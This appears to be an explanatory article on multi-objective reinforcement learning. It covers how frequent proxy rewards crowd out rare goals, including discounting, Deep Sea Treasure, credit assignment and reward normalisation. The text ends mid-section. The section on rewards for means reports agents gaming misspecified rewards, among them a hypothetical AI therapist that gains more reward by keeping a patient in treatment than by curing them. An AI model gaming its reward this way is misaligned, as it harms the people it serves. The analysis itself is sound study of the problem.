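# How frequent proxy rewards crowd out rare long-term goals in multi-objective reinforcement learning

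## Agents that learn from several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Textbook examples have one reward, but designers of real systems usually want several things at once and give the agent a separate reward signal, or reward channel, for each. The study of such agents is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. These agents often learn to collect the frequent, easy rewards and neglect a rare one that matters more to the designer.

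For example, a simulated walking robot might be rewarded at the end of each episode (one attempt of perhaps a thousand steps) for the distance it has covered, and penalized slightly at every step for the energy its motors use. Early in training it moves at random, so it falls over, gets nowhere and uses a lot of energy. Moving less improves its score right away, on every step, so after enough training the robot stands still.

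Engineers who work on legged robots know this outcome well. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) includes a reward for swinging the legs, because without it the four-legged robot could learn to stand still and collect its rewards for planted feet, no slipping and smooth motion. The right fix depends on why the robot stands still. Stating the three possible explanations precisely requires some terminology.

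### Rewards as vectors

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, μ, γ⟩: the possible states S, the available actions A, the probabilities T of moving between states after an action, the reward function R, the distribution μ of starting states and the discount factor γ. Only R differs from the single-reward model. It returns a vector with one entry per channel, so at an ordinary step the walking robot might receive (0, −0.04): nothing for distance, a small charge for energy. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected vector return

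J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

which adds up each channel separately. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by it, so a reward at the end of a long episode counts for less than the same reward now.

Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) describes the critic as a function that assigns each state a single number for how desirable it is. Training uses these estimates to reduce the noise in the policy's updates, so inaccurate estimates make the updates worse.

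Most algorithms maximise a single number. Scalarisation turns the vector of rewards into that number, usually through a weighted sum whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose that, ignoring discounting, standing still returns (0, 0) and a decent walk returns (60, −40). With equal weights, walking scores 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 and standing scores 0. If the weight on distance drops below 0.4, standing scores higher. Aractingi and colleagues observed a milder version of this trade-off on their four-legged robot Solo12. Raising the weight on power loss from 0 to 4 cut average power from 17.7 to 10.2 watts and raised the error in following the commanded speed from 7.9 to 14.5 per cent. The robot followed commands less well because the designers had given more weight to saving power, not because training had failed.

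An agent can also combine its rewards with a non-linear utility function instead of a weighted sum. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, deal with such functions, for which it matters whether one applies the function before or after averaging over episodes. A weighted sum gives the same result either way. For example, suppose the utility is the smaller of two returns, and an agent earns (4, 0) in half its episodes and (0, 4) in the rest. Its average return is (2, 2), which has a utility of 2, but each episode has a utility of 0.

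Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The walk at (60, −40) dominates a clumsier walk at (50, −45), but it does not dominate standing still, which uses less energy. Policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front (strictly, the front is the set of their returns).

Hypervolume measures how good a set of policies is. It is the size of the region of outcomes above a fixed reference point that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. *PRISM* (van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets that point at −100 on every objective. Standing still then covers a square of 100 × 100 = 10,000. The walk covers 160 × 60 = 9,600, of which 100 × 60 = 6,000 overlaps the square. Together, the two policies have a hypervolume of 10,000 + 9,600 − 6,000 = 13,600, so the walk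 adds 3,600.

That figure depends on the units. If distance is recorded in units a tenth the size, 60 becomes 600 and the same walk adds 36,000. Teoh and colleagues warn that hypervolume therefore favours objectives with large numbers, and they rescale each objective to its range on the best front before measuring. A drop in hypervolume also doesn't show which objective got worse. The measure can still be informative. When van der Knaap and colleagues withheld the forward-motion reward of a simulated runner, the half-cheetah, until the end of each episode, the hypervolume was about 9,700, close to the 10,000 of a robot that does nothing. Other returns could give the same hypervolume, but the best weighted return, averaged over many choices of weights, was also near zero, at −1.46.

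### How often, how measurable, how important

A reward is dense if it arrives at every step or nearly every step, and sparse if it arrives rarely, often only at the end of an episode. People who discuss neglected goals tend to treat sparse rewards as if they were also hard to measure and important, but a reward can easily have one of these properties without the others.

How often a reward arrives does not determine whether it is the goal. A bonus for finishing an episode facing north would be sparse but worthless. On the Solo12 robot, the reward for following the commanded velocity arrives a hundred times a second and is the goal, while penalties, which are also dense, keep the motion safe and economical. Aractingi and colleagues report that the agent may learn to neglect the velocity reward and stand still, because standing still reduces several penalties at once.

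Distance covered is easy to measure even if the agent receives it as a reward only once per episode. Vamplew and Foale point to robots that fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. These robots act on camera images, but computing their rewards takes extra equipment such as thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. Such a reward could arrive at every step and still be expensive to measure. Designers usually use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal they intend, because the goal itself is expensive to measure. Proxies are often dense because a quantity that is easy to measure can be measured at every step, but they don't have to be.

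A goal's importance affects the agent only through the size and weight of its reward. To vary a reward's frequency while changing little else, van der Knaap and colleagues let it accumulate unseen and release the running total with a set probability at each step. At a probability of zero, the agent gets everything at the end. The undiscounted total stays the same. They usually delayed the forward reward, but in one set of runs they delayed the energy penalty instead. The half-cheetah's hypervolume then fell to 0.00, meaning that every policy scored about −100 or lower on at least one objective. They interpret this as the agent running as fast as it can while using an extreme amount of energy. Most people would call saving energy the secondary goal here, so delay can hurt a reward however important the designer considers it.

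Agents don't always neglect rare rewards. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot in six-second episodes. The reward for being near a target came only in the last second, while penalties for torque, collisions and jerky motion applied throughout. The robot reliably climbed stairs with a 0.4-metre rise, while a policy trained with a dense velocity-tracking reward managed 0.22 metres. The sparse reward left the robot free to choose its own path and pace. Early in training, a dense reward for moving towards the target made the sparse one easier to learn, and the designers removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum.

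### Three explanations and two tests

One explanation for the robot standing still is that the combined reward favours the proxy. Given the weights and the discount factor, the policy that neglects the goal scores higher than any that reaches it. Training has then correctly optimised the reward the designer specified, and a better algorithm would only find the same policy sooner. Rudin and colleagues met a similar problem. Their robot learned to wait and then dash for the target at the last moment, because discounting gives later penalties less weight. They added a penalty for stalling.

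The rare reward may instead be hard to learn even on its own. A robot that has never reached its goal has no successful episode to learn from, whether or not it is penalized for using energy. Rudin and colleagues found that the critic had more trouble predicting a reward that came only at the end, and that changing the random seed could make a training run fail.

The remaining explanation is that the other rewards make the rare one harder to learn from. The robot could have learned to walk from the distance reward alone, and walking would have raised its combined score, but training on the energy reward led it to behave in a way that kept it from discovering this. This is crowding out, in which an agent learns one objective less well because it is training on other rewards at the same time.

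Two tests can tell these apart. The first compares the combined return of the learned policy with that of a policy known to reach the goal, using the same weights and discount factor for both. The second trains a new agent on the rare reward alone, with the same algorithm and amount of experience.

| Explanation | Combined return of the learned policy | Training on the rare reward alone |
|---|---|---|
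| The combined reward favours the proxy | At least as high as that of the best policy that reaches the goal | May succeed or fail |
| The rare reward is hard even alone | Lower | Fails |
| The other rewards make it harder | Lower | Succeeds |

If a goal-reaching policy earns a higher return than the learned policy, then the learned policy is not the best available, and the agent is not stuck there because the reward favors it. A lower return is inconclusive, because the goal-reaching policy may be inefficient and a more economical walk might still beat standing. The comparison also requires a goal-reaching policy. A designer can write one by hand or train one on a denser version of the reward, but for an unsolved task there may be none.

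The results of training on the rare reward alone can be hard to interpret. This training removes any help the other rewards were giving, such as the temporary reward for moving towards the target that Rudin and colleagues used. One failed run is also weak evidence when success varies with the seed. And the result may be a matter of degree. If an agent covers half the possible distance with the rare reward alone but only a tenth with the others added, then the rare reward is hard to learn by itself and the other rewards make it harder.

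Aractingi and colleagues ran something close to both tests on Solo12, though they did not present them that way. An agent trained on velocity tracking alone learned it fully, so the task was not too hard. For another agent, the penalties were phased in by a factor that rose from 0 to 1. It finished with better velocity tracking and a higher total reward than an agent that faced the full penalties from the start. Both had the same reward function by the end, so the worse behaviour did not earn more reward. The penalties were therefore the likely obstacle. The evidence is good, but each setting had only three runs, and the agent with full penalties may also have faced rough ground from the start, which hurt velocity tracking in a separate comparison. The neglected reward was also dense, so the experiment shows crowding out but does not test the effect of rarity.

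*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a case closer to the first explanation. It collects solutions to a contest in which a simulated skeleton had to walk at a target velocity. One team found that its agents settled for standing still, because the original reward penalised this very little. The team multiplied the penalty by eight, with a cap, so that standing still earned a slightly negative reward while walking at the right speed still earned 10. Even under the original reward, a perfect walker would have scored slightly more than a motionless skeleton. Comparing returns could show whether any walk the agent was able to learn would also have scored more.

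Some researchers design their methods so that the agent does not face rare feedback and trade-offs between objectives at the same time. Thakar (2026), in *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards*, proposes training specialist policies on single sparse objectives and blending them afterwards, but has not yet carried out this plan for sparse rewards.

### Objective mismatch

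The phrase "objective mismatch", often used in discussions of neglected goals, originally described a different problem. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for agents that learn a model of how their environment will respond and then use its predictions to plan. The model is trained for accuracy, but the designer cares about the reward the plans earn. Lambert and colleagues took a model for balancing a pole on a cart and searched for small changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering accuracy. The changes they found cut the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly raising the model's likelihood score, the measure of accuracy. This deliberate attack on one model does not show how often the problem occurs, but across 1,000 ordinary models for the same task, the link between accuracy and reward was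 also weaker when the data went beyond expert behaviour. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys attempts to solve the problem. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still uses the phrase in its original sense.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extends the idea of objective mismatch to language models that learn from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, the language model is trained to score well on it, and separate evaluations judge the result. Lambert and Calandra trace mismatch to the links between these parts, especially the unproven assumption that a higher score from the reward model means a better result on the evaluations. They note that reward models typically agree with held-out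 human preferences only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Their position paper calls for measuring the correlation between reward-model scores and evaluation results, but does not measure it.

In both uses of "objective mismatch", training improves one quantity in the hope that another will improve too. With several reward channels, the term applies when the combined reward ranks policies differently from the designer's goal. An example is a robot that is meant to walk but stands still because standing earns the highest combined reward. If walking would have earned more, the robot has failed to learn the better policy, and the rewards for walking and standing may not need to change.

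## When the combined reward itself favours the proxy

Whether walking earns more than standing still depends on the reward weights, how long each reward continues, and the discount factor. A designer can therefore favour the proxy by accident, with weights that look sensible.

### Frequency as a hidden weight

Suppose an agent can collect a reward c at every step forever. Its discounted return is c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ). A single goal reward G that arrives after T steps is worth γᵀG.

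At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, while a single reward of 1 after 300 steps is worth 0.049. Even if the designer gives both channels the same weight, the first contributes about 2,000 times as much to the return as the second.

Now suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.1 per step forever and a goal worth 100. The goal takes 300 steps to reach, gives no reward along the way, and ends the episode.

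| Discount factor | 0.1 per step for ever | 100 after 300 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 4.9 | Proxy |
| 0.995 | 20 | 22.2 | Goal |
| 0.999 | 100 | 74.1 | Proxy |

Raising the discount factor helps a neglected long-term goal here, but only up to a point. A higher discount factor makes the agent value the future more, which increases the value of the one-time goal reward but also that of thousands of later proxy rewards. The goal is the better choice only for discount factors between about 0.994 and 0.998.

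For some rewards, no discount factor makes the goal worth more than the proxy. The goal is worth more when γᵀ(1−γ) is greater than c/G. The left-hand side is largest at γ = T/(T+1), where it is about 1/817 for a delay of 300 steps. For any discount factor to favour the goal, its reward must therefore be more than 817 times the per-step proxy reward, a ratio roughly 2.7 times the number of steps in the delay. In the example it is 1,000 times as large. If the proxy reward were 0.13 per step instead of 0.1, the agent would do better to ignore the goal at every discount factor.

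These results assume that the proxy reward never runs out and that reaching the goal ends it. If the episode stopped after 300 steps whatever the agent did, then at γ = 0.999 the proxy would be worth only 25.9, far less than the goal. Pursuing the goal would also be better if the agent could return to collecting 0.1 per step after reaching it, since that would be worth 148, compared with 100 for the proxy alone. In both cases, a discount factor close to 1 does help. Before raising the discount factor, a designer should check how long the proxy reward can continue and whether reaching the goal ends it.

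*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two smaller examples in which the best choice depends on the discount factor. In one, the agent can take 10 immediately or wait four steps for 200. The delayed reward is worth 200γ⁴, which is more than 10 when the discount factor γ is above about 0.47. Because the immediate reward comes only once, raising γ above this threshold solves the problem completely.

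In their other example, the agent can take 10 immediately or choose a path that pays 0, then 50, then −50. That path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is above 10 only for discount factors between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is therefore right to take the immediate 10, since the other path is worth only 4.5 to it.

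### Which discount factor works best in practice

Samiei and colleagues also measured how the best discount factor changes with the spacing of rewards. Their agent collected 40 items worth 1 each on a grid, in two clusters of 20. They varied how widely the items were scattered around the centre of each cluster and tried ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. They describe each discount factor γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that affect the agent's choices.

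When the items were close together, a discount factor of 0.938 (a horizon of 16 steps) worked best. When they were more scattered, the best value was 0.969 (32 steps). Larger discount factors also worked better when the number of items per cluster was cut from 20 to 2, especially on the more scattered layouts.

The best horizon varied more between tasks. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding lava cells, which each gave a penalty of 0.1. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well there. Another task had a jackpot of 36 that disappeared after a time limit, along with eight smaller rewards of 0.5. A horizon of 128 steps worked best in that task, and horizons below 32 or above 128 did much worse.

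These results mix two effects of the discount factor. It changes which policy has the highest return and how easily the agent learns. In the lava task, a discount factor of 1 was among the worst choices, even though it makes the agent maximise the plain total of its rewards, which was Samiei and colleagues' main measure of performance. A perfect learner would have scored at least as well with a discount factor of 1 as with any other value. The poor result must therefore come from difficulty in learning, so it does not show that the reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

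The experiments were also small. The agents stored their estimates in a table indexed by position and direction, with no record of which items remained, and most comparisons used five or ten random seeds. The results support choosing the discount factor separately for each task, but the values used in these experiments may not carry over to a robot or a language model.

Samiei and colleagues propose a method that learns a separate set of value estimates for each discount factor and trains a small network to weight them. The agent moved through the three tasks in sequence, and its return stayed between 36 and 40 in each. It collected the jackpot in every run, but was less reliable at collecting the small rewards afterwards. In five runs on the jackpot task, the network gave most weight to discount factors that did poorly when used alone.

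### Atari Skiing

The Atari game *Skiing* became a well-known test of delayed rewards. The player skis down a slalom course and loses points as time passes. Each missed gate carries a five-second penalty, which the game applies only at the end of the run. Several deep reinforcement learning agents that beat people at most Atari games did badly at this one.

Suppose the agent makes 15 decisions a second, each with a time penalty of 1, and a run takes 600 decisions. Missing a gate then adds a penalty of 75 at the end of the run. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces that penalty to 0.18 at the start of the run, which is less than the time penalty for a single immediate decision.

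Even with discounting, steering through a gate is worthwhile if it takes only a few extra decisions. The penalty for missing a gate comes at the end of the run, but so does any time saved by skiing straight down, because the run finishes earlier. Discounting therefore shrinks both by about the same factor. The difference between good and bad runs is still hard to learn, because it is very small compared with the total time penalty of about 100.

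However, the discounted reward can favour not finishing. An agent that had missed two gates would receive a penalty of 150 for crossing the finish line. If it stopped just before the line and nothing else ended the run, it would receive a penalty of 1 per decision forever, which totals only 100 when discounted at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9999, the total penalty for stopping would be 10,000, and the agent would do better to finish.

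DeepMind's Agent57, published in 2020, was the first agent to score above the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including *Skiing*. It trained a family of policies with different amounts of exploration and different discount factors, some as high as 0.9999, and a controller learned which policy to use in each game. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a missed gate is worth about 71 at the start of the run instead of 0.18. Agent57 also differed from earlier agents in other ways, so its success on *Skiing* doesn't show how much the higher discount factor helped.

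### Rewards attached to means

A proxy can also crowd out the goal without any discounting. Designers often reward both a goal and a useful step towards it, and the agent may then earn the most reward by repeating the step and never reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how small the reward for the step can be and still have this effect. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), include the same example.

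The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step, an attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. If it succeeds, the agent enters a state that is a means to the goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

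With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, and leaves everything else correct. The agent that keeps moving now averages 105/102, or 1.03, while the agent that stays at the means averages 5. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore the worst under the true one. Staying becomes the better policy once the reward at the means exceeds εM/(1+ε), or about 0.99, so even a reward of 1 would cause this error. The goal gives far more reward per visit, but the agent can visit it only about once in 100 steps.

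Raising the discount factor would not help here, since the average already counts all future steps equally.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about rewards that mix up what a state pays and what it leads to. They write V* for the value of a state, which is how much more reward than average the agent can expect from it if it acts optimally. A mistaken reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with this value if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

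(1−β)r + βV*,

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the agent receives the value of a state as if it were a reward.

The theorem covers any fixed lower limit on β, however close to zero. In the three-state example, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best under r̂ stays at the means and earns −1. According to the proof, when β is at least 0.1, ε below about 0.033 and M above 900 are sufficient. So a small error in the reward can cause complete failure, but only if the goal is also very valuable and hard to revisit.

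They expect the same problem in other environments where high-reward states are hard to visit often, and where some states that lead to high reward are easy to visit often but give little reward themselves. They leave a general proof to future work and acknowledge that real mistaken rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so and then lengthens the interval. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, it can get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient stops coming.

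Designers sometimes deliberately reward the means to a goal to speed up learning, but such rewards can also come from human feedback. When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, the reward model is usually trained on the assumption that they prefer the clip in which the agent earned more reward. Van Roy gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. A person will usually prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure to one in which it moves away, even if it gets no treasure in either. A reward model trained on this preference will then reward the robot for being near the treasure.

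Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead, the learned reward can equal the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays at the means whenever M is greater than about 1.01. Comparing longer clips should produce a mixture of reward and value. One possible remedy is to model people's choices as depending on both the rewards in a clip and the value of its final state, and to learn the two separately.

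Something similar seems to have happened when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned partly from human preferences. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, without jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues attribute both behaviours to conflation, though they think the learned reward in *Private Eye* also gave credit for nearly catching the suspect, which is a different error.

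### Deep Sea Treasure and the limits of weighted sums

When each reward measures what it should, the designer still has to choose weights, and some compromises between the rewards are not the best policy under any weights. The standard example is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine starts at the surface and searches a small grid for treasure. It receives a time reward of −1 at every step and a treasure reward equal to the value of the treasure it reaches, which ends the episode (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*).

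There are ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away. Cassimon and colleagues warn that the treasures' values differ between publications. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the values in the original version as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The nearest treasure is one step from the start and the furthest is 19 steps away, so their returns for time and treasure are (−1, 1) and (−19, 124). The shortest route to each treasure is on the Pareto front because a better treasure always takes longer to reach.

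If rewards are not discounted, and w is the weight on treasure and 1−w the weight on time, the nearest and furthest treasures have equal scores when 123w = 18(1−w), which gives w = 0.128. Both then score about −0.74. To match them, the treasure worth 50 would have to be no more than eight steps away, but it is 14 steps away and scores −5.8. The furthest treasure is best when w is higher than 0.128, and the nearest is best when w is lower. The treasure worth 50 and the other seven between these two are never best.

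On a graph of the two returns, policies with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Finding the best policy means moving that line outwards until it touches the last available point. If the front bulges outwards, lines with different slopes touch different points. The front in Deep Sea Treasure is concave (it curves inwards between its ends), so a line of any slope touches one of the ends last. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) describe this as a fundamental limitation of weighted sums in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*.

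Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested this in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by training agents with 11 different pairs of weights. Using a weighted sum, the agents found two of the ten optimal policies, which were going to the nearest treasure and going to the furthest. The agents used a discount factor of 0.9, which shrinks the distant treasure more than it shrinks the total time cost. By the same calculation as before, this raises the treasure weight at which the two policies tie from 0.13 to 0.30. Consistent with this, the agents went for the furthest treasure when the treasure weight was 0.4 or more and for the nearest when it was 0.3 or less. At a treasure weight of 0.2, an agent would therefore go for the nearest treasure with discounting and the furthest without it.

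Neural networks don't remove the limitation. The version of *gTLO* (2022) that used linear weights learned from images but also converged on the two extremes. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a modified map because only two policies on the original map can be best under a weighted sum.

Non-linear scalarisation can reach the compromises. Van Moffaert and colleagues used the Chebyshev function, which measures how far each return falls short of the best value seen so far and multiplies each shortfall by its weight. The goal is to minimise the largest weighted shortfall. With a weight of 0.85 on time and 0.15 on treasure, this is 15.3 for the furthest treasure, 18.5 for the nearest and 11.1 for the treasure worth 50, the lowest of the ten. A weighted sum with the same weights and no discounting would choose the furthest treasure.

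In their experiments, Chebyshev scalarisation found eight of the ten policies. It almost never found the treasure worth 24, which is one step closer than the treasure worth 50. Van Moffaert and Nowé caution that the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because standard algorithms compute a policy's value by adding rewards step by step, and Chebyshev scores don't add up this way. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) again found that Chebyshev scalarisation did much better than a weighted sum but missed part of the front. Both methods also lost some solutions they had found earlier in training.

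The limitation matters less if the designer cares only about averages over many episodes. A submarine that picks the furthest treasure two times in five and the nearest the rest of the time averages 50.2 in treasure and 8.2 steps per dive, which is better on both counts than always going for the treasure worth 50. But three dives in five bring back a treasure worth 1, so this approach doesn't suit someone who needs a reasonable result every time.

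An algorithm can do well on some versions of Deep Sea Treasure without being able to find such compromises, because these versions change the treasure values so that the front bulges outwards. The convex version in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* has values that rise from 0.7 to 8.2 and 11.5 and then level off at 23.7. *Deep Sea Treasure* in MO-Gymnasium, a software library for testing these algorithms, also uses a convex map by default, so researchers who want the concave front have to select it.

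## Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

An agent may never learn to reach the goal, even when doing so earns the most reward. It has to come across the goal by chance and then work out which of its earlier actions led there. Meanwhile, training on the other rewards keeps changing the same network.

### Finding the reward

A test problem called deep sea (not the same as Deep Sea Treasure) shows how unlikely a chance success can be. In the version in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At every step it drops one row and moves either left or right. It finds a treasure worth 1 only if it moves right every time. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

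On a grid with N rows, an agent that moves at random finds the treasure with probability 1/2ᴺ per episode, or about one episode in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a million for N = 20. Osband and colleagues tested three agents on grids of up to 50 rows and gave each agent 10,000 episodes. In that many episodes, random play has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the treasure at N = 20. Only Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm designed for exploration, kept learning as the grid grew.

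*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which the chest in the last cell holds either a treasure or a bomb that gives a reward of −1. The agent can't tell whether the trip is worthwhile until it reaches that cell.

In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) found the same difficulty with a simulated robot that had to lift a box. As they raised the target height, a standard agent stopped solving the task in a reasonable time. This agent already used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent reached instead. That helps only if the agent sometimes reaches something similar to the real goal.

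Language models have the same problem when they earn reward only for a correct final answer. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers are wrong. If the model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts on average, eight sampled answers will all be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

### Tracing the reward back

Some rare rewards are easy to find. For example, a robot might receive a reward equal to the total distance it traveled at the end of every episode. It still has to work out which actions earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

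Many algorithms do it one step at a time. They keep an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s, and after each step they apply the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Each state learns only from the state that follows it, so news of a reward travels backwards one step at a time.

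Suppose a path of 20 steps leads to a reward of 1, with no discounting, a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates that start at 0. The first success raises the estimate for the last state before the reward to 0.1. The second raises the estimate for the state before that to 0.01. The starting state's estimate doesn't change until the twentieth success. It is only 0.002 after 100 successes and reaches half the correct value after about 200.

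On this fixed path, the number of successes needed grows in proportion to the delay. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates can grow exponentially with the delay. Many algorithms speed up learning by passing part of each prediction error directly to earlier states, but that part shrinks with distance. If it shrinks by 10 per cent per step, 12 per cent is left after 20 steps and 0.003 per cent after 100.

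Slow credit assignment does more harm when a more immediate reward encourages the wrong action. In one of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' tasks, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The agent will therefore prefer the correct opening only once it credits that opening with more than 100 of the final 150. Without the immediate rewards, any positive credit would be enough. The immediate rewards thus make the delayed one harder to learn from, though the experiment didn't include a version without them to measure by how much.

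The alternative to step-by-step updates is to wait until the episode ends and credit each action with all the reward that followed it. The first action gets credit after a single success, but it also gets credit or blame for everything else that happened in the episode. Suppose a good first action adds 1 to the return, and each of 100 later steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the return has a standard deviation of 10. To estimate the difference between two first actions with a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs 800 episodes of each, or 3,200 if there are 400 noisy steps.

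Noise in the return can come from other reward channels. If a robot's energy cost varies from step to step, that variation goes into the same return as the reward for reaching the goal and makes the goal reward's effect harder to detect. A frequent reward can therefore slow down learning about a rare one even if the two don't conflict. A good critic reduces the problem by subtracting the part of the return it can predict.

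### Totals paid at the end of an episode

Some rewards are hard for the critic to predict no matter how long it trains. Consider a simulated runner that receives its forward reward as a single total at the end of each episode, as in the experiments by van der Knaap and colleagues. In one episode, it runs steadily and will receive 60. In another, it lies on the ground most of the time, then gets up, and will receive 10. Near the end of both episodes, the runner has the same pose and speed.

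If the reward arrived at every step, the critic would only have to predict the reward from the remaining steps, which is the same in both cases. When the reward arrives as a total at the end, the critic has to predict 60 in one case and 10 in the other from the same information. If the two cases are equally common, its best prediction is 35, which is off by 25 each time. The algorithm then treats the runner's latest stride as 25 better than expected in the first episode and 25 worse in the second, although the stride caused neither difference.

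Adding the running total to the critic's input solves this problem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call explaining away. A network that learns to predict the total can read it from the final state and give no credit to the earlier actions that produced the total.

Their method trains a network with memory to predict the final return at every step, using the changes between consecutive states. The agent's reward for each step is the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 20 to 30 after a stride, the agent gets a reward of 10 for that stride. A correction at the end keeps the total reward the same, so the best policy doesn't change. On 52 Atari games, the method scored higher than the standard algorithm on 29 and lower on 23, and its clearest gains were on games with long delays.

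Some late rewards don't have this problem. Rudin and colleagues' robot earned its reward for being near a target in the last second of the episode. That reward depends on where the robot ends up, so the robot's current position and the time remaining help predict the reward.

A network with memory can also cope with a short delay in reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to watch ten symbols and then reproduce them in reverse order. One version gave a reward of 0.1 for each correct symbol, and another gave the same total at the end. An agent with a GRU, a common type of memory network, succeeded in 91 per cent of episodes with immediate rewards and 90 per cent with delayed rewards. However, this was an easy test of delay because episodes lasted at most 19 steps and ended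 at the first mistake, so the network could calculate the total from the number of symbols it had reproduced.

### Competing inside a shared network

A reward channel with large returns also changes the network's weights more than one with small returns, because the size of an update depends on the size of the prediction error. The earlier comparison, at a discount factor of 0.99, was between a reward of 1 at every step and a single reward of 1 after 300 steps. A new critic that predicts 0 for both makes an error about 2,000 times as large on the first.

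*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in a single agent that learned 57 Atari games at once. It argues that some games dominate training because their rewards are larger or more frequent. Researchers usually dealt with this by clipping rewards, often to between −1 and 1. But clipping teaches the agent to collect many rewards instead of large ones, and a game with frequent rewards still produces larger returns than one with rare rewards. Returns also change as the agent improves, so designers can't choose the right scale in advance.

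PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each game. It trains the critic to predict the normalised return (G − μ)/σ instead of the return G, and it rescales the policy's updates in the same way. Whenever μ and σ change to new values μ′ and σ′, it adjusts the weights w and bias b of the critic's last layer:

w′ = σw/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

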